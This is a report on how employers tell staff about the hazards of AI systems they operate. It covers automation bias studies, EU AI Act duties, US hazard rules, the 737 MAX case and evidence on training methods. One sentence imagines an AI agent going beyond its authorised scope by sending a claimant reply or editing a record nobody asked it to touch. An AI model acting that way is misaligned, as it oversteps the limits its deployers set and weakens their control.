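# How to Tell Staff About the Hazards of the AI Systems They Operate

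## Operators, hazards and what telling people can achieve

Hazard communication is everything an organisation does to tell people at work what can cause harm and what to do about it, including documents, labels, training and ordinary conversation. It developed around chemicals and machinery. Employers now need it for AI systems too, because these systems fail in ways that are hard to foresee, and the nurses, insurance staff and control-room workers who run them or act on their output usually have no background in computing.

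An operator is a person who runs, supervises or acts on the output of a deployed AI system at work. For example, a triage nurse may use a tool that reads referral letters from family doctors and proposes how urgent each one is. She has the letter in front of her, so she can check the proposal in a minute or two before accepting or changing it. A claims handler at an insurer may see a model's summary of an accident report next to a suggested payout. The handler could open the original report but has a daily quota to meet. A supervisor of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, such as answering customers and updating their records) watches several at once and steps in when one makes a mistake. The supervisor often learns of an action only after the agent has taken it.

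"Operator" has other meanings in AI policy. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an operator under the EU's AI Act is a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor, so the hospital is an operator and the nurse is not. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic's AI models should behave, operators are those who build on the company's programming interface, as distinct from end users. In this report, the developer builds and supplies the system (EU law says "provider"), and the deployer puts it to use and directs operators such as the nurse.

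A hazard is a property or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm. The risk it poses depends on how likely and how severe that harm is. If a triage tool misreads handwritten dates, that is a hazard. The risk depends on how many letters have handwritten dates, and on whether the misreading delays a hearing test or a cancer appointment. A developer can know of a hazard for months before anyone can quantify the risk.

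### The hazards an operator meets

The most familiar hazard is probably wrong output that looks right. A language model's false summary reads as smoothly as a true one, and a triage tool shows a wrong urgency class in the same box as a right one. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a synthesis of earlier literature with no new data, lists fluency and apparent objectivity among the reasons people approve a recommendation without checking it.

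Systems also fail on inputs unlike their training data. In *You vs. the Robot Factory*, Sadowski (2025) imagines a ventilation system trained in dry California that malfunctions in humid Florida. Its cameras fail to recognise some workers because the training images came from an unrepresentative sample of people. For the triage nurse, the counterpart might be a letter about a rare disease, or one in a format the tool has never processed.

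Some systems also change after operators have learned how they behave. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction meant to make its models less wordy, found that in combination with other changes it hurt the quality of the code they wrote, and withdrew it four days later. This was one of several changes that spring, and the company had been looking into users' reports since early March. It had trouble distinguishing them from the normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not at first reproduce the problem. Safe Work Australia, the national body responsible for Australia's model workplace safety laws, explains that a business has to review its control measures before a software update that is likely to bring new risks.

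An agent can act outside its authorised scope. For example, an agent told to draft replies to claimants might send one, or edit a record that nobody asked it to touch. When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, and Ahmed and colleagues warn that errors can then grow along the chain and become hard to trace.

Some of the harm falls on the operators. Safe Work Australia lists work paced by computers, jobs that increasingly consist of reviewing AI output, and the harder mix of tasks left once a machine takes over the routine ones. Operators may also lose skill, but this harm is slower and the evidence for it is thinner. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues that followed 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres before and after AI assistance became routine there. In colonoscopies without the AI, the share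 in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each period lasted only three months and the study was not randomised, so a different mix of patients could account for some of the fall.

Sadowski argues that safety professionals already know most of the harms at the end of these chains. His article, which the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) funded, proposes an "algorithmic hygiene", named after industrial hygiene, the discipline that measures and controls exposures at work. Software isn't physical, so it cannot burn or crush anyone, but it can change how likely a machine or a chemical is to do so. A self-driving forklift can hit people just as older industrial robots could, but when and how often this happens differs. The imagined ventilation system can go wrong because its training data came from the wrong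 climate, its sensors are fouled, a hacker interferes, or workers override a puzzling behaviour that was protecting them. Each of these routes leads to chemical exposure, a hazard with a long literature. The exception is psychosocial harm, which an algorithm can cause directly by changing how people work. Sadowski includes even the fear of an injury that never happens.

An employer can therefore measure a good deal without understanding the model. Sadowski's "hazard-side" method does this by comparing the air quality under a smart ventilation system with that under a traditional one. A hospital could likewise compare how long urgent patients wait before and after it introduces a triage tool. "System-side" questions about training data and design are also useful, but usually the developer has the answers. Sadowski similarly divides remedies into changes to the work, which an employer can make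 alone, and changes to the software, which it has to request.

Sadowski based the framework on an informal literature review and conversations with practitioners, and he offers it as a starting point. The views are his own and not NIOSH's official position, although *Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace* (Sadowski and Howard, 2025), which he wrote with the institute's director, summarises the framework on the NIOSH website. Sadowski writes about harm to workers, so the framework has to be extended to cover a case like the nurse's, in which a wrong urgency class harms a patient.

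### Automation bias and complacency

Most of these hazards cause harm only if the operator fails to catch the error. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking the evidence, as when a nurse reads a worrying letter, sees "routine" on the screen and doubts her own judgment. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants, as when a nurse has stopped opening the letters. Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones, which also harms patients.

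*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much wrong advice can sway trained people. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide on the next steps in care. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the readers believed was from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave readers reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the next 40. The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher.

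| Experience of the readers | Number of readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions influenced the readers very strongly, and the effect was weaker but still present among those with an average of more than 15 years' experience. The readers did not copy every suggestion, since that would have given them 100% in the third column and 0% in the last. The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made the finding look worse than it was.

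It is less clear how much of this carries over to a hospital. The experiment is a simulation from before 2025, with made-up suggestions and no patients waiting on the result. Three in ten suggestions in the main set were wrong, which Sánchez notes is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Even so, the experiment may not exaggerate the problem, because readers who see an error every few images have more chances to grow suspicious than readers who see one a week. The comparison is also between right and wrong suggestions, so we can't tell from it how the same people would have scored with no suggestion.

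A smaller study in Sánchez's review does have that baseline, and it covers cancers that the AI failed to flag. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test set, so the exact figures should not be generalized far. Still, telling operators only that "the tool sometimes raises false alarms" doesn't warn them that they may miss more cancers when the tool fails to flag them.

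AI systems can be worth using despite these hazards. Sánchez also reports a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. If a warning frightened staff into ignoring such a system, they would lose that gain. Operators need to know when to rely on the output and when to check it. Whether training can remove automation bias is a separate question.

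### What makes a hazard poorly understood

Chemists and toxicologists have studied the dangers of common factory solvents such as toluene for decades. They know at what temperature toluene's vapour can catch fire, which organs it affects and at roughly what exposure. Each drum behaves like the last, so the supplier can write the hazards down once. The main difficulty is getting people to read them.

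The developer of an AI model tests it on a sample of tasks before release, and customers then use it on others. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks revealed failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, and that the company then paused access. A hazard is poorly understood when whoever issues the warning does not yet know its cause, how often it occurs or what triggers it, though they may know one of the three.

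Wide use of a system does not by itself teach operators its hazards. Hundreds of US hospitals ran the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of life-threatening reactions to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians who used the program had not discovered this, because each of them saw one patient at a time and could not judge an error rate from individual cases.

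### An example: forty triage nurses

In an invented hospital, 40 triage nurses use a tool that reads referral letters and proposes an urgency class for each, and 3% of its proposals are wrong. Some are too low, so a sick patient waits, and others are too high, so a patient who could wait takes an early appointment from someone who could not. Each nurse handles 50 letters a day and sees an average of 1.5 wrong proposals. If the errors fall at random, she sees none on about one day in five (0.97 to the power of 50 is roughly 0.22). When all 40 nurses are working, the hospital averages 60 wrong proposals a day among 2,000 letters.

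A nurse who accepted every proposal unread would be right 97% of the time. It would be strange if nobody became complacent.

Suppose the hospital knows the 3% error rate because specialists re-read a sample of letters, but neither the hospital nor the developer knows what triggers the errors. The hazard is then poorly understood, even though its frequency is known. A notice that "3% of proposals are wrong" would be true, but a nurse could act on it only by reading all 50 letters in full, which is the work the hospital bought the tool to save. Knowing which letters to distrust would help her far more.

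That knowledge may be scattered among the nurses. Suppose the tool goes wrong whenever the doctor mentions the alarming symptom in a postscript, which happens in one letter in 500. A single nurse sees such a letter about once in ten working days and is unlikely to notice a pattern, but the 40 nurses together see about four a day. If they catch some of these errors and somebody collects their corrections, the pattern could become clear within a few weeks.

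### Where telling people ranks among the remedies

Safety professionals would not start with a notice anyway. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* ranks the ways of dealing with a workplace hazard, and an employer should work down the list from the top:

1. Eliminate the hazard.
2. Substitute something safer.
3. Engineer a barrier between the hazard and the people.
4. Organise the work so that people meet the hazard less often or less intensely.
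5. Protect the individual with equipment such as gloves or a respirator.

In the invented hospital, elimination means switching the tool off. Sadowski urges employers to keep that option open wherever a trained algorithm does no better than people or simpler software. He suggests that a switch on the door may be safer than a camera system that exists only to stop a dangerous machine when somebody walks in. Switching the tool off has a drawback if the nurses had a backlog before it came. Substitution might mean using a program that sorts letters by fixed rules, though NIOSH cautions that one should compare the substitute's risks with the original's. An engineering control could withhold the tool's proposal whenever a letter is partly unreadable. Organising the work includes limiting the number of letters per shift, having some of them read a second time, and training staff. Protective equipment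 has no real counterpart here, because nothing staff could wear would protect against a wrong sentence.

Telling people about a hazard ranks with training on the fourth level because the top three levels work without much human action, whereas the lower two demand, in NIOSH's words, "significant and ongoing effort by workers and their supervisors". A filter that withholds doubtful proposals acts on every letter, but a warning works only if the operator heeds it each time, even when tired and with 30 letters still to go. The results for the mammogram readers give some idea of how likely that is. The ranking is a rule of professional practice, and estimates of how much the levels differ have to come from accident studies, such as those in the Campbell review of workplace safety interventions.

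Staff still need information about hazards, partly because the better controls take time to introduce and leave some risk. NIOSH sees a use for administrative controls while an employer is putting other measures in place. Engineering controls also depend on information more than their rank in the hierarchy of controls suggests. The workers in Sadowski's example override the ventilation because nobody has explained what it is doing, and a nurse who finds the urgency class blank may take it for a glitch and enter "routine".

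The case for telling staff is stronger when a hazard is poorly understood, because the controls in the middle of the hierarchy require a description of the hazard. An engineer cannot build a filter for letters with postscripts until somebody has noticed the postscripts. Elimination requires no such description, so a hospital can either switch the tool off or keep it and tell the nurses what is and is not known about the hazard. If the hospital keeps the tool, the people who read the letters are best placed to find the missing description.

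## Who has to tell operators what

In most workplaces, information about an AI system's failures passes from the developer to the deployer's purchasing or IT department, then to a line manager, and then to the operator. EU law on AI regulates the first handover in some detail and the last one loosely. US law regulates every such handover for chemicals but almost none for AI.

### What gets lost on the way

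Suppose the developer of the invented hospital's triage tool noticed the trouble with postscripts during testing. Its engineers have seen eleven cases and cannot explain them. Somebody now has to decide whether to include the problem in the documentation. They could leave it out because eleven cases are weak evidence, a fix may be coming, and a rival discloses nothing similar in its brochure. If they include it, they may well write "performance may vary with document structure", which is true but too vague to help a nurse.

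The hospital's purchasing team reads the documentation to decide whether to buy the system. It wants one overall figure, so it keeps "97% correct" and probably drops the sentence about document structure. The line manager then writes to 40 nurses about logins and start dates, and adds that they should use their clinical judgment. Nobody has lied, and each person has kept what their own decision required. But a nurse has to decide about a single letter, and the purchasing team has already dropped the one fact relevant to that decision.

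### The EU AI Act, duty by duty

The AI Act reserves its detailed duties for high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III lists their use. Others are high-risk because they are products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, or because they help keep such products safe.

Article 13 requires providers to give deployers of a high-risk system instructions for use that state its intended purpose, the accuracy the provider measured, the known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower that accuracy or create a risk, and the arrangements for human oversight. The instructions must be comprehensible to deployers. A hospital's IT department could understand a document that a nurse could not use, and the article does not require a separate version for the nurse. It also does not require providers to list what they have investigated but could not explain.

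Article 14 also places a duty on the provider, who must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves oddly, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Awareness is a modest goal. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions swayed even radiologists with years of training in reading images. A provider could satisfy this part of Article 14 with a paragraph about automation bias, and the requirement doesn't oblige anyone to measure whether overseers catch more errors afterwards.

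The deployer's duties are in Article 26, and they come closest to a duty to tell operators about hazards:

- The deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- It must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that normal use creates a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use, and it must report serious incidents immediately.
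- An employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system on them at work.

The last duty concerns people who are subject to a system, such as staff whose shifts it allocates. They must be told that the system is in use, but not how it fails. This duty may not cover a nurse who uses the tool on patients' letters. The first duty covers operators, but only those to whom the hospital assigns oversight. It is unclear from the text whether that means all 40 nurses or one senior nurse who reviews a sample of their work.

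These articles do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for enforcement. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the duties cover an Annex III system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if it is substantially modified afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are modified. A private insurer could therefore buy a high-risk system in 2026, leave its design unchanged, and never have any duties to its staff under Article 26.

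Many operators will fall outside these rules whenever they take effect. Control-room staff at an electricity company are likely to be covered, because Annex III includes safety components in the supply of power. It also includes triage of emergency patients, but a tool that sorts referral letters would more likely be covered as a medical device, if it is covered at all. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so a model that suggests payouts after car accidents probably falls outside. An agent that answers customers' questions probably does too.

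For factory machinery, the Omnibus instead requires the Commission to write AI requirements into the separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect a list of provisions that includes Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 26. The machine's maker will therefore have to supply information about its AI, but the factory's duty to pass it on will have to come from ordinary workplace safety law.

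The Omnibus did strengthen one handover that often goes wrong. When a company turns somebody else's general AI system into a high-risk one, for example by building a triage tool on a chatbot, that company becomes the provider. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must inform it of "known limitations and failure modes" and can be fined for failing to do so. This is largely the information operators need, but the duty is owed to another developer. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

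### The literacy duty before and after July 2026

Article 4 is the exception, because it covers every provider and deployer of AI and has applied since 2 February 2025. The insurer with the payout model therefore already has this duty to its claims handlers. *EU AI Act* reproduces the original wording, which required organisations to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who use AI on their behalf. Since 27 July 2026, they have had to take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, and a new sentence says they need not guarantee any individual's level.

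The legislators explained in the preamble that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small ones most. How much the change matters is debatable, because "to their best extent" was already a loose standard. Still, an employer whose course left half the staff confused had some reason to worry under the old text, but can now point to the course as evidence that it complied.

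*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that the article does not require standard training, a certificate or an AI officer. The regulator expects organisations to consider the risks of the specific system in the context where they use it, and to include contractors. It also warns that poor literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if someone is harmed, and advises organisations to keep records of what they did.

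Article 4 does not oblige an employer to tell operators about a particular known failure, to find out whether they understood, to tell them again after a model update, or to collect what they have noticed. Bundesnetzagentur recommends refresher courses and regular evaluation but does not require them. An hour-long video on how language models work could plausibly count as a supporting measure, although it would not teach operators to check for a postscript.

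Older law fills part of the gap. The EU's framework directive on safety at work, Directive 89/391/EEC of 1989, requires employers to inform workers about risks to their health and safety, consult them on new technology, and train them when it arrives. These duties apply to AI too, and the duty to consult provides a legal basis for two-way exchange. But the directive protects workers, not other people the system might harm, such as a patient who waits too long because the urgency class is wrong.

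### The American rule for chemicals

The US Hazard Communication Standard is an example of a law that requires hazard information to reach workers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, issued it in 1983, at first for manufacturing. A chemical's manufacturer or importer must classify its hazards, label the container, and supply a safety data sheet with 16 fixed sections. The employer must keep the labels on, make the sheets available in the work area on every shift, and train workers before they first handle the chemical and again whenever a new hazard is introduced. The employer must also keep a written programme that lists the hazardous chemicals on site and explains how it meets these duties, and workers may ask to see it.

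Each handover therefore has a named sender, a named recipient and a document that an inspector can request. Results are mixed on whether workers understand the data sheets.

The standard requires manufacturers to review existing evidence but not to run new tests, so some hazards may remain poorly understood. If a manufacturer finds no relevant information for a heading on the sheet, it must say so there rather than leave the space blank. Workers can then see, for instance, that the manufacturer found no information on whether a substance harms the lungs. Article 13 of the AI Act has no such rule, though developers could follow one with very little effort.

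The deadlines would need to be shorter for AI. A chemical manufacturer has three months to add significant new information to the data sheet and six months to revise the label, but the instruction that made Anthropic's models write worse code in April 2026 was in effect for only four days.

No US workplace rule appears to do the same for AI. OSHA can use the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. But a hazard that the developer itself cannot describe is hard to call recognised, and the clause does not cover errors such as a wrong payout, which cause no physical harm. Some states require notices about AI at work. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois employers that use AI in decisions such as hiring and discipline have had to tell staff. Like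 the EU's notice to affected workers, this notice is for the people subject to the decisions, not the staff who operate the system.

### A federal label for clinical software, withdrawn

The closest American equivalent to a data sheet for AI is a health care requirement that is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. These cover who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, and its performance, according to Nonalgorithmic's essay on the change, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

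ONC's final rule HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026, removes the attributes and the accompanying duty to manage the tool's risks. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, so the old duty formally stands until then. ONC based its decision partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information.

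That may well be true, and Nonalgorithmic concedes it, but the essay argues that the main readers were hospital committees, not clinicians on a night shift. The committees used the attributes to decide whether to buy a tool, and later to compare its behaviour with what the vendor had promised. Low readership at the bedside therefore shows that the label failed as a message to operators, which is a reason to write them something better, but not that the hospital could do without the information. A hospital can't pass on information it doesn't have. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirement.

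Hospitals can still demand the same information by contract. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that many of the removed functions will depend on contracts and market expectations. Nonalgorithmic suggests writing all 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and asking for them again at each model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural clinic may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), but it is unclear whether it would ask for transparency again.

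### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has stricter rules on informing operators than any of the fields above, and it also has the best-documented case of those rules failing. The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, were larger and mounted further forward than those on the previous 737, and this changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which used the reading of a single sensor to decide when to move part of the tail and push the nose down. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610, and the crash killed 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar sensor failure on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

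Boeing knew of the danger years earlier. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic, according to the final report on the aircraft by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives (2020). The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the airlines or their pilots about this. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. That year its chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who set the training requirements agreed without knowing how much Boeing had expanded the system.

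Pilots who already flew the older 737 therefore moved to the MAX after a short computer course that did not cover MCAS. The committee reported that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a million dollars per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

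Boeing argued that describing MCAS in the manual would only have added clutter, because pilots had already memorised a procedure that works whenever the tail surface moves by itself, whatever the cause. Anyone who writes for operators has to make cuts of this kind. But Boeing's argument depended on pilots recognising the situation within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this by moving the tail surface alone, without the alarms that a failed sensor also sets off. Indonesia's investigators listed the missing guidance on MCAS among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash.

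They also found that information was lost between operators. The crew that flew the same aircraft the evening before had the same fault, switched off the electric control of the tail and landed safely. Their entry in the maintenance log left out important symptoms, and the next crew took off without knowing about them.

After the first crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that described the symptoms and repeated the procedure, and a few days later it told them about MCAS by name. The second crash came four months later. Flight data indicate that the Ethiopian crew switched off the electric control, could not move the tail by hand at the speed they had reached, and then restored the power, and MCAS activated again. Information alone had not made the aircraft safe, and before the MAX returned to service in late 2020, Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and activate only once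 per event, and the FAA required simulator training.

The case resembles AI in how the system was handed over. The developer knew something its customers did not, and it had a commercial reason to present the system as needing little training. AI developers have the same incentive, since a tool that requires two days of training is harder to sell. The developer also expanded the system while others were still relying on an earlier description. Operators continued to think of the system as if it were the previous version, as the nurses might after an update to the triage tool.

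The comparison fails because Boeing knew what to tell pilots. MCAS followed fixed rules, and Boeing could have explained on one page what triggered it and how to stop it. Honest, early one-way communication would have given pilots most of what they lacked. The developer of the triage tool may be unable to write such a page, because nobody has yet worked out why the errors occur. The tool's errors are also harder to notice. Two crashes led to public investigations and the grounding of the fleet, but the tool can assign 60 wrong urgency classes a day for months without anyone opening an inquiry. Pilots are also licensed professionals who train regularly in simulators, and hazard information still failed to reach them. A claims handler with a daily quota and a login guide is in a weaker position.

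### Who owes what to whom

The table leaves out general workplace safety law and contracts. "High-risk duty" means a duty under the AI Act that applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

| From and to | Legal duty | Good practice |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to deployer | EU: instructions for use with known limits and risks (high-risk duty, Article 13). US: source attributes for certified clinical software until 28 December 2026 | State what is unknown; give notice of every update that could change how the system fails |
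| Developer to a company that builds a high-risk system on its product | EU: known limitations and failure modes, unless the developer has ruled out such use (Article 25) | Share them for other uses too |
| Deployer to operator | EU: measures to support AI literacy (Article 4, now); competent, trained overseers with authority and support (high-risk duty, Article 26) | Name this system's failures and unknowns, say what to do, and check that people understood |
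| Employer to workers subject to the system | EU: notice before use (high-risk duty, Article 26) | Explain what the system decides and how to challenge it |
| Deployer to developer | EU: monitoring information, risks and serious incidents (high-risk duty, Article 26) | Pass on operators' corrections, including minor ones |
| Operator to deployer | None in the AI Act | Report surprising outputs, in working time |

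## Choosing between one-way warnings and two-way exchange

An employer that knows something about a hazard can send staff a notice or talk with them, and the law mostly leaves the choice open. A one-way warning is a message to which the sender expects no reply, such as a label, a lecture or an alert on the screen. In two-way exchange, operators ask, answer and report, and whoever issued the warning changes the message or the system in response. Many safety professionals recommend exchange, but the studies behind that advice are hard to read, because researchers have used words like "two-way" and "engaging" for at least three things:

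- Active practice: a nurse works through ten old letters, some with wrong urgency classes, and finds out which errors she caught.
- Dialogue: she can ask the person who issued the warning whether the errors also affect children's referrals, and get an answer.
- Return flow: she tells the issuer what she has noticed, and the issuer acts on it.

A hospital can give staff hands-on practice, a chance to ask questions, or a way to report back without providing the other two. A simulator offers practice with nobody to question, and a nurse can fill in a report form without speaking to anyone. If the trigger of a hazard is unknown, reports from staff matter most, because practice and questions can only spread what the issuer of the warning already knows.

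The view that risk communication should be a conversation became standard in the late 1980s. In *Improving Risk Communication* (1989), a committee of the US National Research Council defined risk communication as "an interactive process of exchange of information and opinion" among individuals, groups and institutions. The committee was mainly concerned with public disputes over technology and the environment, and it argued partly on the democratic ground that people who bear a risk should have a say in it. That argument holds even if conversation prevents no accidents, so it isn't evidence that two-way exchange would help a hospital's nurses catch more errors.

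In a 2005 white paper for the International Risk Governance Council, the German sociologist Ortwin Renn recommended matching the form of communication to how well a risk is understood. In his scheme, simple risks call for little more than routine instruction, complex risks require experts to compare evidence, and uncertain risks require the people affected to help decide how much caution is right. A hazard with an unknown trigger is an uncertain risk. Renn's scheme is a reasoned recommendation rather than an experimental result.

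Employers seem to follow this theory less often than researchers endorse it. *Risk communication about work-related stress disorders in healthcare workers* (Emal, Tamminga and colleagues, 2022) defines risk communication at work as an interactive dialogue between employers, workers and occupational health professionals. It reviews 17 programmes for preventing stress disorders in health care staff. None was designed primarily as risk communication, and most did not start from what the staff believed about the risk. In one exception, researchers worked out the course content in conversation with nurses and built the exercises from cases the nurses brought. The review describes what the programmes contained, so it can't show whether that one worked better.

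### Safety training: practice, mostly

*Relative effectiveness of worker safety and health training methods* (Burke, Sarpy and colleagues, 2006) provides the best-known evidence for engagement. It pooled 95 quasi-experimental studies with 20,991 participants and sorted the training into three levels. The least engaging were lectures, pamphlets and videos; the moderately engaging were programmed instruction and feedback; and the most engaging were hands-on training and behavioural modelling (watching someone do the task properly and then doing it). As training became more engaging, workers learned more, and accidents, illnesses and injuries fell further. *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)* (Mariani, Petruzziello and colleagues, 2022) reports that the most engaging methods were about three times as effective as the least engaging at building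 knowledge and skill. All three levels improved safe behaviour, so the results there were less clear-cut.

These categories mainly test the effect of practice. In EHS Today's *Expert*, a trade-press report on the research, Burke stresses dialogue, which he thinks helps trainees work out what causes what and prepare for events they haven't met. That is plausible, and operators of poorly understood systems need both skills. But hands-on courses usually combine practice, feedback and dialogue, so the comparison cannot show which of them helped.

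A later meta-analysis of 113 studies by Burke's group, *The Dread Factor* (2011), tested whether the advantage of highly engaging training depends on the severity of the hazard. Such training did considerably better than less engaging training where the hazard was severe, such as an explosion or a toxic release, and about the same where it was mild. Burke (2011) concludes in his summary that employers should direct their spending on costly training to workers in highly hazardous settings, most of whom were not receiving it. The evidence again concerns practice more than exchange. The proposed mechanism is that dread of the hazard makes people want to learn. This may not carry over to a triage nurse, because a wrong urgency class endangers the patient and not her.

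Newer meta-analyses find that training works, but they don't show which mode is better. *The Effects of Industry Risk Level on Safety Training Outcomes* (2022), which covers 100 samples, found that training improved every outcome it measured, especially knowledge, but that an industry's risk level had inconsistent effects across outcomes. This weakens the idea that danger reliably makes training more effective, although an industry's risk level is a cruder measure than the severity of a particular hazard. *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety* pooled 157 studies and also found a clear overall benefit. It grouped the studies by content, motivational strategy and whose safety was at stake, but these groupings don't show whether a notice or a conversation works better.

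Burke and colleagues' comparison could also mislead because they averaged all the results for each level of engagement and compared the averages. If the hands-on courses happened to involve keener workers, longer sessions or easier tests, the resulting difference would look like an effect of engagement. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) reduced this problem by using only randomised trials and, for the question of engagement, only those that directly compared a more engaging course with a less engaging one.

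Of 22 randomised trials of safety training, seven compared levels of engagement, and only four of those were of adequate quality. Three of the four measured behaviour. The median advantage of more engaging training was 0.06 standard deviations, below the 0.10 that the reviewers had set as the smallest effect that would count. This means the average worker with the more engaging course behaved more safely than about 52% of those with the less engaging one. Training of any kind, compared with no training, had a median effect on behaviour of 1.09 standard deviations, which puts the average trained worker ahead of about 86% of the untrained. The median effect of training on health, however, was roughly zero.

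Robson and colleagues judged the evidence on engagement insufficient; they did not conclude that engagement is useless. Two of the three behaviour trials used very short sessions about hearing protection. In one, car workers spent 30 minutes with either an interactive program or a video, so contact time was equal, but the interaction was with a computer. In the other, construction workers had either a tailored program with practice or a commercial video, and both groups could ask questions. Both trials therefore tested practice, and neither compared people who could question the issuer with people who could not.

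The largest effect in the four trials, 0.60 on skin disease, came from German nursing schools. Some students had seven sessions over three years, with lectures, group problem-solving and practice with individual feedback, while the others got one information sheet. The difference might come from the amount of training rather than the dialogue. A fair test of dialogue would give both groups the same facts, training time and practice, and vary only whether trainees could question someone who knew the hazard. No study in Burke's or Robson's reviews comes close to this design.

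### Workplace accidents: discussion among colleagues and with supervisors

Accidents are a tougher test than knowledge or behaviour. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews in social policy, covered 100 studies and 120 interventions. Sixteen of the studies were randomised trials, 30 compared groups before and after a change without randomising, and 54 followed accident figures over time. The results support the hierarchy of controls:

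1. Engineering controls reduced injuries most, particularly when they worked without anyone having to decide to use them.
2. Programmes that combined several measures across an organisation had moderate to strong effects, more so if they included engineering.
3. Laws and enforcement had smaller effects, but these can add up because they reach so many workers.
4. Efforts to improve the safety climate (staff's shared sense of how much safety counts), for example by training leaders to talk about it, had modest effects over short follow-ups.
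5. Training, coaching and feedback aimed at individuals did less, and training did not work in the absence of other efforts.

Notices and conversations both rank near the bottom of this list, but conversations do somewhat better. The reviewers found limited evidence that intensive group discussion has a strong medium-term effect. The evidence on information campaigns is also limited, and it suggests they have no effect on accidents, so posters about automation bias probably won't help much.

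The best example of discussion comes from a study of drivers at Televerket, the Swedish state telephone company, by Gregersen, Brehmer and Morén (1996). They compared driver training, group discussion, an information campaign and a bonus for accident-free driving with a control group, with roughly 900 drivers in each group. The discussion group had the largest fall in accident risk. Its members met in small groups, talked about problems they had on the road and what could be done about them, and each decided on something to change.

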